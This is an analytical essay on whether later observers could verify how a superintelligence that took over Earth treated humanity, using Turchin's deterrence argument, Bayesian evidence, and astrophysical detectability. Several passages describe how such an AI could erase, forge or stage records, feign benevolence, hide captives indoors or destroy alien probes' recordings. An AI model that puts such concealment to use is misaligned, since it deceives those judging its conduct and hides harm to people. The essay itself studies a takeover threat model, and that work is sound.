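# Checking or faking a superintelligence's record of how it treated its creators

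## The argument from later observers and what would count as evidence

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far better than humans at nearly every task. Much of the writing on its dangers concerns a superintelligence that has gained control of Earth and is indifferent to people. Such a system ("the AI" from here on) might kill its creators, meaning its builders and the rest of humanity, without hating them, because it would have other uses for their land, energy and atoms.

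Some writers reply that indifference need not be fatal. Even an AI with no concern for humans might spare them out of prudence, because somebody may turn up later who cares how it behaved. That observer could be an alien civilization, an AI that aliens built, or a rival AI from Earth. Laid out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. An observer may turn up.
2. The observer would treat the AI according to its past conduct, for example by refusing to trade with an AI that killed its creators, or by attacking it.
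3. The observer can learn what that conduct was.
4. The AI foresees all this when it decides what to do with its creators.
5. Sparing them costs the AI less than the loss it should otherwise expect.

This section examines the third premise. Proponents of the argument have written far more about the other premises, but the argument fails without this one. A judge who cannot tell a kind AI from a cruel one has to treat them alike, so an AI that knows this gains nothing by being kind.

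### Where the argument came from

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of the argument, without aliens, as a way to deter a rogue AI. Humans would promise that any friendly AI they later built would simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead, and switch off each one that destroyed its simulated humanity. A real rogue AI could not tell whether it was real or simulated, so it would have a reason to behave. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017, revised 2021) widened Nelson's proposal. It addresses the AI directly, in the hope that a system still improving itself will read it, and gives around forty separate reasons for leaving humans alive.

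A judge who runs the simulation can look up what happened in it, which satisfies the third premise. But Donald Hobson, commenting on an early draft, objected that an AI that values only what happens in the real world will act as if it is real even when it suspects that it isn't, because its actions inside a simulation achieve nothing it cares about. Turchin answered that real observers can play the same role as simulators. Alien AIs, or a second AI that humans built in another country or in secret, may eventually find out that this one turned on its creators, and trust it less in future deals. This meets Hobson's objection, but an alien can't simply look up what happened and has to piece the facts together from whatever evidence has survived and reached it.

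The idea of alien peers came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "Hail Mary" proposal would give an AI the goal of following the lead of hypothetical AIs elsewhere in the multiverse. Turchin's argument requires only that somebody might observe the AI and judge it by how it treats the weak, as people judge a person's morals by how that person treats pets, children or employees. Humans would be the weak party after takeover (the moment from which the AI controls what happens on Earth and what leaves it). Turchin also proposes a bargain in which the possible observers, including aliens, owners of simulations and the AI's own descendants, all agree to take the AI's preservation of human values as evidence of benevolence.

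Turchin estimates that sparing humanity would take about a millionth of the AI's resources. If the AI commanded a galaxy, that share would still give humanity the energy of 100,000 stars. For the simulation version of the argument, Turchin guesses minimum probabilities of 0.5 that the AI is in a simulation, 0.1 that the simulation is a test of its behaviour, and 0.1 that the test concerns violence towards its creators. Multiplying these gives 0.005, which is 5,000 times the share of resources required.

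Turchin offers no such calculation for aliens, but one is easy to construct. Suppose the same half per cent applied to a real observer, and the AI would lose everything if the verdict were bad. Kindness would then be worthwhile if it lowered the AI's chance of condemnation by as little as one part in 5,000. Even weak evidence could therefore make the bargain attractive to an AI, as long as it still separated kind AIs from cruel ones by some small margin after a cruel AI had done its best to appear kind.

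A reader of Turchin's 2017 version objected that humans have an obvious stake in arguing against their own extermination, whether or not their arguments are sound, so the arguments are weak evidence. Turchin replied that some of the arguments, such as offers of a deal, do not depend on the motives of the person making them. The reader was not persuaded, since people can make deals in bad faith and ask questions chosen to manipulate. The same objection applies to an AI vouching for its own conduct, and the AI, unlike Turchin, can also rearrange the evidence.

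*Time to Think about ASI Constitutions* groups Turchin's message with two later letters, one by James Miller and one by the post's own author. All three appeal to the AI's interest rather than to human welfare. Miller's letter, written with three co-authors in 2023, contains two forms of the observer argument. Treating humans well may signal trustworthiness to aliens, who might be biological themselves, and seizing human possessions may look to other AIs like a breach of property rights. The letter also briefly supports the third premise by suggesting that aliens may have picked up electromagnetic signals from Earth or may be watching the planet now. *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), a reworking of that letter, raises a difficulty for the fourth premise, which is that a mind with radically different concepts might not understand such arguments.

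*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence) gives the fullest recent statement of the argument. It starts from the "grabby aliens" model of Robin Hanson and colleagues, in which some civilizations expand quickly through space and humanity is early in cosmic history. On that model, other civilizations will probably appear later, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. The argument requires only that the AI be unsure whether such aliens exist.

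The post adds a claim about evidence. Two AIs that don't know which of them is stronger might not risk opening their internals to each other, because doing so could expose their goals and weaknesses. Living creators are a signal outside the AI's mind, which a stranger could in principle check without either side exposing its internals. The author concedes that the welfare of a distant species may be very hard to verify, cites a friend's worry that the AI might alter people to smile for the cameras, and admits to having no strong response. The best reply in the post is that a kind AI would want its kindness to be visible, and might welcome inspectors or build durable records. Even so, the author calls verification "one of the weaker links in the argument" and ends by asking whether distant parties could ever credibly observe how an AI treats its creators.

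### How much depends on finding out

Some arguments for restraint don't require a later observer to reconstruct and judge what an AI did. Thompson (2025), an economist, models an acquisitive superintelligence that holds back from taking everything. In the model, when several such AIs compete, humans can flee from one to another, and this competition limits how much each AI takes. When one AI has a monopoly, it has a stake in humanity's future output, which gives it a reason not to ruin the people who produce it.

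Decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty, offers another reason for an AI to spare its creators, one that doesn't depend on evidence of its conduct. An AI that follows causal decision theory picks the action with the best expected effects, so an observer's good opinion matters to it only if its conduct can cause that opinion, which requires evidence to reach the observer. An AI that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were choosing for every agent that reasons the same way. It might spare its creators because it wants similar AIs elsewhere to be restrained too, and this reason holds even if no one ever learns what it did. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that the motive to preserve humanity is strongest for an AI of this second sort. That may be right, but the argument relies on correlation between similar minds. If an AI's reason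 for restraint is that somebody will judge it by what it did, that observer has to find out what it did, whichever decision theory the AI follows.

The remaining premises are also open to question. *What Can We Say about the Cosmic Host* (2026) examines Bostrom's idea of a "cosmic host", powerful agents whose preferences might amount to norms for the whole universe, as a series of assumptions that must all hold. One is that a superintelligence can discover what those agents prefer. The AI must therefore be able to learn the norms, and the observers must be able to learn whether it kept them. The observers also may not care. The *Progenitors* post grants that humans might count for as little in a negotiation between superintelligences as honey bees have in human strategy. Whether such observers exist and what they would value can stay open here, because any answer that leaves the argument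 standing still raises the question of evidence.

### What the observer would be trying to learn

"How did the AI treat its creators?" covers several questions, some much easier to answer than others. The easiest is whether any humans are still alive. Whether they live well is harder. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* points out that preservation could mean anything from a thriving and largely autonomous humanity to people kept alive in conditions nobody would think worth living in. Turchin's hints about "minimal benevolence" include preventing extinction and unbearable suffering, leaving people free, and not rewriting their minds against their will. An observer could perhaps confirm from a head count that humanity is not extinct, but could not learn from it whether the AI had rewritten anyone's mind.

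Turchin separates general benevolence, which is sincere, from instrumental benevolence, which an AI displays to an outside observer and drops once nobody is watching. The argument from later observers can only produce the instrumental kind, since it is meant for an AI that does not care about humans. An observer looking for a trustworthy partner would want to know which kind motivated the AI, and the survival of humans does not show this.

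This problem is worse if sparing humanity takes few resources. If it takes a millionth of what the AI has, the fifth premise looks secure, but such a small gift is weak evidence of the AI's character. The *Progenitors* post compares it to a philanthropist who gives away a sliver of a fortune for the sake of reputation, and suggests that much greater generosity would be a more reliable signal. That is a fair point about character, but it has less force if the AI only has to prove how it behaved, which is already hard. Humanity was still spared, and an observer may reasonably prefer an AI that behaves well for selfish reasons to one that killed everybody.

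### Traces, records and how to corrupt them

A hypothetical manager has run a remote care home alone for ten years when an inspector arrives to find out how the residents fared.

A trace is a physical effect of a past event from which someone can infer the event. Scratches on the inside of a bedroom door are a trace, and so is the worn path to the garden. The record is all the traces, documents and testimony about the past that the inspector can reach, including the manager's logbook and anything the residents can tell the inspector.

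Erasure means destroying traces so that nobody can infer the event, as when the manager sands down the scratched door or burns the logbook. Forgery means making traces of an event that did not happen, such as a log of hot dinners that nobody served. Erasure can leave a gap that an inspector may notice. Forgery fills that gap, but the false traces may contradict other evidence.

Staging differs from forgery in that everything on show can be real. The manager seats three well-fed residents by the fire and keeps the other forty locked upstairs. The three may answer every question honestly, but the inspector is misled by assuming that the other forty are treated as well as they are. Tests for forgery can't detect this, because nothing the inspector sees is fake.

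An independent record is one that the agent under judgment could neither alter nor destroy. Suppose an inspector compares a home's logbook with a grocer's ledger of everything the home ordered, which the manager has never had access to. If the logbook lists food for forty-three people and the ledger lists food for three, the inspector should believe the ledger. But even an independent record can be incomplete. The ledger shows what food the home bought, but not whether the manager threw it away. If an AI controlled Earth, independent records would be hard to find. A radio warning that humans sent to aliens before the takeover would qualify, because the signal would already be light-years away and moving too fast for the AI to catch.

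### How much a record is worth

Suppose an observer finds what looks like a record of kindness. How far should it change the observer's mind? That depends on the likelihood ratio: the probability of finding this evidence if the AI was kind, divided by the probability of finding it if the AI was not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

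odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a kind AI would leave such a record with probability 0.95, allowing a little for accidents, and a cruel AI (shorthand for any AI that was not kind) would manage to fake the same record 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, so an observer who began at even odds ends up only about 51% confident that the AI was kind, even if the record is impressive. If a cruel AI succeeds only 1% of the time, the ratio is 95 and the same observer ends up about 99% confident. The last column below is for a more suspicious observer, who starts out thinking that one AI in ten is kind.

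| Chance that a cruel AI produces the same record | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in kindness, starting from 50% | Confidence in kindness, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 17% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 51% |
| 1% | 95 | 99% | 91% |

The ratio is far more sensitive to the cruel AI's success rate than to the kind AI's. If a kind AI became perfectly reliable at documenting its kindness, up from 95%, the ratio would rise only from 95 to 100. If a cruel AI's success rate rose from 1% to 2%, the ratio would halve. A kind AI would surely want to build durable records and invite inspectors, but knowing this does not help much, because an observer learns from the records only to the extent that a cruel AI could not build the same ones.

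Having more evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Ten pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 each would multiply to a ratio of about 1,000 if a cruel AI had to fake each one separately and could fail at each one separately. But if a single forger with full control makes all ten together, the fakes will all succeed or all fail. Their combined ratio may then be no more than 2, and it could stay about that low even for a million diaries from one source.

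The fourth premise raises another difficulty. The chance that a cruel AI leaves a record of kindness depends on both whether it can and whether it tries. An AI that had never thought about later observers would have little reason to fake anything, so its traces might be quite accurate, but it would also have no reason to spare anyone on the observers' account. The argument is aimed at an AI that expects to be judged, and that expectation also gives the AI a motive to forge its record.

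### Three observers

Who is looking makes a large difference to these numbers. Three cases cover most of what the proponents have in mind.

A distant watcher never comes to Earth, so it cannot dig or ask questions. It has only light, radio waves and anything else that crosses interstellar space. From 1,000 light-years away, it sees Earth as it was 1,000 years ago. After takeover, the AI also controls what leaves the planet, but it cannot reach the watcher's archive, including anything collected before takeover. The main difficulty is that the AI's treatment of humans may make no difference to what the watcher can see.

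A visitor who arrives later can, like the inspector, examine ruins, take samples and talk to any people it finds. But the AI has controlled the territory since takeover, and on the grabby aliens model it may have had hundreds of millions of years to clean up and rehearse. The AI can erase, forge and stage evidence, so the visitor has to ask whether anything it finds was ever outside the AI's control.

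A rival present at the time, such as the second AI that Turchin imagines humans building in secret, would have watched at least part of what happened and kept its own memory of it, so it would not have to infer the past from remains. That memory is an independent record of the period if the AI being judged cannot access it. But the rival may gain from damaging the AI's reputation, or from keeping quiet if it was an accomplice, so anyone who hears its account later has to assess the rival as well as the AI. The rival also has to survive, and an AI that controls Earth may have gained control by eliminating its rivals.

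## What observers at interstellar distances could see of events on Earth

An observer who never comes near Earth can learn about events there only from light, including infrared and radio waves, which takes years to arrive. Someone 250 light-years away who looks at Earth today sees it as it was in 1776, and will not see today's events until about 2276.

### Light from before and after the takeover

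After the takeover, the AI can arrange what distant observers will see of Earth, but it can't change light that has already left, and that light will reach them well before any ship the AI sends.

A commenter on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a post that proposes broadcasting a warning while humans still control their transmitters, calculated how large this head start can be. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so light takes 2.5 million years to get there. A ship at 90% of light speed takes 2.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.78 million years, and arrives about 280,000 years after the light. At that speed the gap is 11 years for every 100 light-years of distance. At 99% of light speed, the head start for Andromeda shrinks to about 25,000 years.

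The comment is about defence, since the Andromedans could use the time before any ship arrived to arm themselves. They could also use it to copy whatever they had recorded and scatter the copies. The AI's broadcasts, unlike its ships, would travel as fast as human signals, so its version of events could arrive the day after the last free human transmission, adding to the record without replacing anything in it.

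The light that the AI cannot alter mostly shows humans before the AI had power over them. The observer wants to know what the AI did with that power, but nearly all the light that bears on this left Earth after the takeover. A violent takeover would be an exception. If the AI killed millions of people while it was still fighting for control, it could not alter the light from those events.

### How far Earth's present signals carry

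A technosignature is a sign of technology that someone could detect from a distance. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) asked how far away humanity could detect a copy of itself. They assumed the technology of about 2024, plus a few instruments still in development, such as the Square Kilometre Array (a very large radio telescope) and NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory. They counted a signal as detected if it was five times as strong as the noise. In the table, an astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

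| Sign of technology | Greatest distance for detection |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, as once used at the Arecibo telescope | 12,000 light-years |
| NASA's Deep Space Network calling its spacecraft | 65 light-years |
| Laser beam for communicating with spacecraft | 5.9 light-years |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution at its 1980 peak | 5.7 light-years |
| All mobile phone networks together | 4.0 light-years |
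| Radio transmitter of a Voyager-type spacecraft | 0.97 light-years |
| City lights | 0.036 light-years (about 2,300 AU) |
| Excess heat of Hong Kong | 30 AU |
| The International Space Station crossing the Sun | 1.3 AU |
| A 41-metre metallised balloon, found by radar | 0.145 AU |
| A lander on the Moon's surface | 8,600 km |

The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so only the first four entries in the table would be detectable from there. Planetary radar would be harder to detect than its figure suggests, because it sends a narrow beam at an asteroid or planet for a limited time, and an alien would notice only if it happened to lie along the beam. The radar and Deep Space Network signals also have not yet had time to travel as far as the table suggests. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) says that no one more than about a hundred light-years away can yet have learned that Earth has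 a technological civilization.

Aliens may have better equipment. The distance at which a radio signal can be detected grows with the square root of the receiver's collecting area, so 100 times the area gives 10 times the range. Detecting an Arecibo-type radar from Andromeda would take about 43,000 times the collecting area that Sheikh and colleagues assumed, equivalent to a single dish some 40 kilometres across. This estimate, like theirs, ignores the smearing of the signal over long distances. An old civilization could surely build such a dish, but it would learn only that somebody on Earth had a powerful transmitter.

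Even signals that no one has faked are hard to interpret. Sheikh and colleagues point out that rapidly rising pollution could look like either reckless industry or a deliberate effort to remake the planet.

### Why detecting a signal is easier than reading it

The formula behind the radio distances shows why. In simplified form:

range ∝ √(transmitter power ÷ receiver noise) × (listening time ÷ channel width)^¼

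A receiver can pick out a faint steady tone by listening for a long time in a very narrow channel. The 12,000 light-year detection range for planetary radar assumes an hour of listening in a channel 0.01 hertz wide. But a signal must keep changing to carry a message, and the receiver must detect each change before the next one comes.

Suppose the same transmitter, the most powerful radio transmitter that humans have built, sends ten bits a second. The receiver then has a tenth of a second for each bit, and the signal occupies about 10 hertz. The ratio of listening time to channel width falls from 360,000 to 0.01, a factor of 36 million. The range shrinks by the fourth root of that factor, about 77, from 12,000 light-years to about 150. At ten bits a second, a page of plain text would take nearly half an hour to send. At a million bits a second, enough for modest video, the range is about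 half a light-year.

Ordinary broadcasts and phone calls are harder still. The 4 light-years for mobile networks is the range of their combined output, in which millions of weak signals overlap. An observer could use the daily rise and fall of that output to work out how fast Earth rotates and roughly where the transmitters are. But to hear a conversation, the observer would have to separate one call from all the others and decrypt it.

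A distant observer might notice that Earth's radio emissions had stopped, even if it had never understood them. The silence might mean that everyone had died, or that the survivors had switched to cables.

### The Sun as a lens

Pictures would be more informative than radio noise, and astronomers have proposed a way to get them. The Sun's gravity bends light that passes close to it, as a lens would, and the bent rays begin to meet about 548 AU away, more than three times as far as Voyager 1 has travelled. A telescope there, on the opposite side of the Sun from a distant planet, would show the planet's light as a thin ring around the Sun. Aliens could do the same with their own star, so estimates of how well humans could photograph a distant Earth-like planet also suggest how well aliens could photograph Earth.

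The lens shrinks the image of an Earth-sized planet 100 light-years away to a disc about 1.3 kilometres wide. A one-metre telescope can't capture the whole image at once, so it has to fly from point to point, measuring the brightness of the ring at each stop to get one pixel. This is difficult because the lens blurs the image so badly that most of the planet's light at any stop comes from parts of the planet other than the one being measured. The ring also shines through the Sun's corona, the glowing gas around the Sun, which is about a thousand times brighter than the ring.

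Turyshev, Shao and colleagues (2018), in the NASA-funded study *Direct Multipixel Imaging and Spectroscopy of an Exoplanet*, projected kilometre-scale detail at up to 100 light-years. A later estimate by Willems (2018), one of the study's co-authors, was far less optimistic. *Photometric Limits on the High Resolution Imaging of Exoplanets* calculated that a single telescope would need 1,200 years to make a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image of an Earth-like planet at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. The image is blurred, so to recover each pixel a computer has to subtract the stray light from all the others. This leaves about a thousandth of the original signal, so each measurement has to be a thousand times as precise. Precision improves only with the square root of observing time, so the blur multiplies the time needed by a million.

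*Resolved imaging of exoplanets with the solar gravitational lens* (Turyshev and Toth, 2022) cut the estimated time for the same image to about 14 months. For a planet as close as Proxima's, the image is nearly 60 kilometres wide, so the telescope stops to take measurements about 60 metres apart. Turyshev and Toth argue that measurements this far apart contaminate each other much less than adjacent ones would, which shortens the imaging time by a factor of 60², or 3,600. They fault Willems for ignoring these gaps, but Willems modelled pixels 12.6 metres wide with a one-metre telescope and counted the stray light from the rest of each pixel. The disagreement seems to be about how to treat that stray light, and the 14-month estimate may well be optimistic.

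Who is right matters less for this question, because several telescopes could share the work, as Willems notes. Even on his figures, a civilization that could send a thousand of them would need only a little over a year.

Turyshev (2026), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens*, simulated a harder case, an Earth at 30 parsecs, or about 100 light-years. He started from a photograph of Earth taken on the Apollo 17 mission, added realistic noise and errors, and tried to reconstruct the original. Because the planet is much further away, he used a grid of only 128 by 128 pixels, each about 100 kilometres wide. The reconstruction recovered details of 200 to 230 kilometres. At half an hour per pixel, one telescope would need about 11 months. In the simulation, clouds, the planet's rotation and calibration errors degraded the image more than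 the lens's blur did. The study tests whether the image can be recovered from such data, but doesn't establish whether anyone could fly the mission.

Such an image would show continents, and perhaps the largest cities as smudges. At 100 light-years, even a perfect lens of this type would have a theoretical resolution limit of about half a kilometre, hundreds of times too coarse to show a person. Long exposures also hide brief events. A week-long massacre would not show in an image that took a year to collect, unless it changed the landscape.

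### What it would take to see people

How large would an ordinary telescope have to be to see people outdoors from 100 light-years away, if it had to distinguish details one metre across?

To make out details one metre across on Earth from a hundred light-years away, an observer would first need a telescope about 4 AU wide, which is wider than the orbit of Mars. At that distance, 9.46 × 10¹⁷ metres, one metre covers an angle of about 1.06 × 10⁻¹⁸ radians. The smallest angle a telescope array can resolve is roughly the wavelength of light divided by the array's width, so for green light, with a wavelength of 550 billionths of a metre, the array must be 5.2 × 10¹¹ metres wide, or 3.5 AU. A single round mirror must be 1.22 times as wide, or 4.2 AU.

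It also has to collect enough light. Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, calculates that a fully lit Earth 10 parsecs away would send 7.84 × 10⁻⁴ photons per second to each square metre of mirror, for each nanometre of the spectrum. From there:

1. At 100 light-years the planet is about three times as far away, and its light is 9.4 times weaker. This leaves 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ photons.
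2. Visible light spans about 300 nanometres, so the whole planet supplies 0.025 photons per second per square metre of mirror.
3. Earth's disc has an area of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres. One sunlit square metre therefore supplies about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ photons per second.
4. To collect one photon a second from that square metre, the observer needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ square metres of mirror, ten times the surface area of Earth.

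If a person makes a patch of ground 10% darker than its surroundings, the observer needs about 2,500 photons to be sure that the difference isn't noise. At one photon a second, collecting them takes over 40 minutes, which is longer than most people stand still. To follow somebody walking, the mirrors would have to be thousands of times larger still. This calculation leaves out clouds and the glare of the Sun.

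In *Are we visible to advanced alien civilizations?*, Osmanov (2023) did a similar calculation for buildings. An array 10 AU wide could resolve a structure 10 metres across from about 3,000 light-years away, but each mirror would have to be several million kilometres wide. The four steps above give a width of about 4 million kilometres for his targets, so the two calculations agree well. Osmanov concludes that only a civilization able to use the entire output of its star could build such an array. Because light takes time to arrive, observers 3,000 light-years away could make out the pyramids, but those more than about 60 light-years away could not yet see any artificial satellites.

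No law of physics rules out seeing living things on Earth from interstellar distances. Schneider, Léger and colleagues (2009), in *The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterisation*, expected humans to need many centuries before they could see the shapes of living things on even the nearest exoplanet. A civilization that has been expanding for a hundred million years could have had far longer to develop the technology. But it would have to build the instrument and keep it aimed at Earth during and after the takeover, and no telescope would show it what happens indoors.

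### Which events would show

The loss of the planet would be the easiest change to notice. If the AI took Earth apart for materials, Earth's reflected light would disappear, and an observer who had been tracking the planet would know that something drastic had happened.

Distant observers could also detect a large increase in waste heat. On Osmanov's figures, humanity uses about a ten-thousandth as much power as Earth receives from the Sun. If the AI's industry increased that power use 10,000-fold, the planet would give off roughly twice as much heat as it absorbs from sunlight, which an infrared telescope could detect. Smaller changes in the air or in night lighting would be visible only to closer observers or with better instruments.

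If a superintelligence killed everyone on Earth, what observers at other stars could see would depend heavily on the method. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) works out how various ways of ending human civilization would look from that distance.

A global nuclear war would produce a flash of gamma rays. From 8 AU away, closer than Saturn, the flash would look about as bright as a fairly near gamma-ray burst, an explosion in another galaxy. The flash would need at least a billion times more energy to be detectable from outside the solar system. The radioactive fallout would make the upper atmosphere glow green for several years, which a telescope somewhat better than those of 2015 might detect. Dust would darken the sky for about a decade, but an asteroid impact could do that too. Stevens and colleagues conclude that an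 observer would need to see several of these signs in quick succession to be confident of the cause.

An engineered disease that killed every human would leave much less for distant observers to detect. Decaying bodies release methanethiol, a sulphur gas with no known source other than life. Stevens and colleagues estimate that the whole human population would give off about 100,000 tonnes of it over a year, and sunlight would break it down quickly. One of the products, ethane, would last less than a year. If scavengers ate some of the bodies, there would be even less gas. The gas would be a more promising signal only if the disease also killed the animals, which together weigh about a hundred times as much as humans.

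An AI could kill all eight billion people without a distant observer seeing anything at the time. The observer might notice later that the lights had gone out or the pollution had cleared, but these are poor evidence that people had died. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025) simulates how Earth would look to planned telescopes in ten scenarios set a thousand years from now. In one, the air holds about 70 times as much carbon dioxide as today. Humans survive in all ten, but in three the planet's spectrum is identical to that of Earth before agriculture. One of those three would still be detectable through radio beacons and city lights about 800 times as strong as today's. In the other two, only a picture of the surface would reveal the inhabitants.

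A clean, dark Earth could mean that humanity is thriving or that it is gone. A bright, polluted Earth is also inconclusive, because the industry might belong entirely to the AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the lights go out within a century under 60% of kind AIs, because they give people better ways to live, and under 80% of cruel ones, because no people are left who need lighting. The likelihood ratio of kind to cruel is then 0.75, so an observer who started at even odds and saw the lights go out would be 43% confident that the AI was kind.

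Captivity and misery are harder to detect than death. A billion prisoners in heated, well-lit buildings would give off the same light and heat as a billion free people. An AI that rewrote people's minds would not change the planet's spectrum.

This affects what an AI would have to do to satisfy a distant observer. Suppose that a kind AI dismantles Earth 1% of the time (after moving everyone somewhere better) and a cruel one does so half the time. A missing planet then favours cruelty by 50 to 1, while an intact planet favours kindness by only about 2 to 1. An AI that feared distant observers would therefore have a reason to leave the planet in place, but almost no reason to leave anybody alive on it.

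### A probe already in the solar system

Almost all of these limits come from distance, so an observer with a probe near Earth could avoid them. Haqq-Misra and colleagues call a flyby or probe the most conclusive way to find technology on another planet. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* suggests that aliens may already be watching Earth while mostly hiding their presence.

The probe would still have to be quite close. In his 2025 survey, Turyshev found that a spacecraft within about 0.1 AU of a planet could in principle get both the sharpness and the light needed to map it. Seeing people would require a sharper image. To resolve one metre, the probe would need a mirror 10 kilometres wide at 0.1 AU, 260 metres wide at the distance of the Moon, 10 metres wide at an altitude of 15,000 kilometres, and less than 30 centimetres wide in low orbit. At the Moon's distance, light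 is no longer a problem, because each square metre of mirror collects over a thousand photons a second from a sunlit square metre of ground.

A probe this close could count people in the streets, see whether farms and roads were in use, and detect a city emptying within a week. It could also pick up ordinary radio and television, which would give it human testimony as well as pictures. It couldn't see indoors, so an AI that confined people to buildings could hide how it treated them, but probably not the fact that they had stopped going outside.

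Sending such a probe here would be hard, but perhaps not prohibitively so. Schneider and colleagues warned that at 30% of light speed, a dust grain a tenth of a millimetre across would hit with the energy of a 100-tonne body moving at 100 kilometres an hour. Crawford (2010), in *A Comment on "The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterization"*, replied that they had exaggerated the obstacles and that designers could cope with dust on probes travelling at about a tenth of light speed. *Reply to 'A Comment on "The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterization"'* (2010) still predicted that humans would wait several centuries to see metre-sized organisms on exoplanets. The dispute hardly matters for aliens with a long head start, since they could also send a slow probe and wait.

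Whether an alien probe could have reached Earth by now depends more on why it was sent. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* starts from the hypothesis that civilizations don't visit planets that merely have life, and send probes only after they detect artificial radio signals. If so, few probes could have arrived yet, because Earth's radio signals have been travelling for only about a century. For each light-year of distance, the signal takes one year to go out and a probe moving at a tenth of light speed takes ten years to reach Earth. Any probe here today must therefore have come from within about nine light-years, a region that contains only ten or so stars. If aliens do send probes to planets that merely have life, this limit doesn't apply, because Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years.

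Humans would probably not have noticed a small probe. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, and Sheikh and colleagues' radar detection range of 0.145 AU (about 22 million kilometres) is for a shiny balloon 41 metres wide. The same radar could detect a metal sphere one metre wide only within about 3 million kilometres, and only if the operators already knew where to point it.

The AI could search much harder, since it would have the whole solar system to itself and could send craft to inspect every asteroid. If it found a probe that had stored its recordings on board, it could destroy the recordings. Reports would be safer if the probe sent them home as it made them, because the AI could not recall those already on their way. But an ordinary spacecraft transmitter is detectable from nearly a light-year away, so to avoid detection the probe would need a narrow beam that missed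 the AI's receivers.

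## Whether the traces of past events can be erased

The known laws of physics never turn two different pasts into exactly the same present. If somebody burns the only copy of a letter, the precise state of the smoke, ash, heat and light from the fire therefore still depends on what the letter said. For this reason, Aaronson, in *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, does not rule out that a civilization in the very far future could reconstruct the letter. But he thinks no technology anyone can seriously envision could do it, and he compares the task to unscrambling an egg.

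Mason's *Quantum Darwinism*, a philosophical study of records in physics, describes two ways of learning about the past that match these two senses. Retrodiction takes the entire present state of a system and runs the laws of physics backwards. For Mason, a record is a limited part of the present, such as a photograph, that someone can read while ignoring everything else. The laws of physics allow retrodiction in principle, but any realistic observer needs a record.

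### Why events leave so many traces

The philosopher David Lewis argued that an event leaves far more traces than anyone would need to infer that it happened. He imagined President Nixon pressing the button for a nuclear attack and the signal vanishing on its way to the rockets. No war follows, but Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is very slightly warmer, and light carrying the image of his finger has left through the window. Wiping the button would remove the fingerprint but leave the other traces.

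Lewis held that many separate combinations of these traces would each guarantee, given the laws of nature, that Nixon pressed the button. Before the event, few combinations of conditions would guarantee it, and often only one would. Lewis called this difference between past and future the asymmetry of overdetermination.

*Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (Cleland 2001) uses the asymmetry to defend sciences such as geology against the charge that nobody can test claims about the remote past. A volcanic eruption scatters ash, pumice and basalt, and a geologist can infer the eruption from any of an enormous number of small samples. Predicting the eruption is much harder. Similarly, a criminal who wants to erase the traces of a shooting has to remove each footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately, but could have prevented them all by not firing the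 gun. Cleland accepts that traces may make a past event only highly probable, but thinks this is enough to justify searching for a "smoking gun", a trace that favours one explanation over its rivals, such as the iridium and shocked quartz that pointed to a meteorite impact when the dinosaurs died out.

A culprit who has to eliminate traces one at a time will probably miss at least one. If a crime leaves 10,000 traces and the culprit has a 99.9% chance of eliminating each, the chance of eliminating them all is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But this assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Someone who melts the whole crime scene destroys thousands of traces at once. Cleland's criminal wants to remove the evidence and leave everything else looking normal. This is far harder than an AI's task if the AI doesn't mind leaving a lake of molten rock, though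 the lake would itself be evidence that something had happened.

Philosophers have also challenged the argument itself. Turner (2005), in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, replied to Cleland that even if an event leaves more than enough traces to settle what happened, investigators may have no way to work it out. Lewis had already conceded much of this, since he thought most traces were too small, scattered or complicated for any human detective.

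In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga objected by pointing to processes that never seem to run backwards, such as cooling and mixing. Suppose someone has just fried an egg, and we change the motions of the molecules in the kitchen by an amount too small for anyone to notice. If we then use the laws of physics to trace this altered state backwards, we will almost certainly not find a raw egg in its shell. We will find a bizarre past in which the fried egg formed by chance, even though the kitchen looks identical. Visible traces therefore don't guarantee what happened unless we also assume that the universe began in an orderly state, which makes such pasts extremely improbable. Detectives can safely assume this, but the example is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to reconstruct the burned letter by retrodiction, because a tiny error about the present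 can produce a completely wrong past.

### How light makes copies

Physicists have estimated how quickly some traces multiply. Quantum Darwinism, a framework developed by the physicist Wojciech Zurek, describes how an object's surroundings copy information about it. For a grain of dust in sunlight, the process works like this:

1. Photons, the particles of light, arrive from the Sun and bounce off the grain.
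2. The way each photon scatters depends slightly on where the grain is, so the photon carries away a faint imprint of the position.
3. One photon may not reveal the position, but a small batch will.
4. The next batch carries the same information again, so several observers can each catch a different batch and agree on where the grain was without touching it.

The name comes from Zurek's comparison between the quantum states that spread and the fittest organisms. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of several positions at once, but its surroundings can make many copies only of definite alternatives such as "here" and "there".

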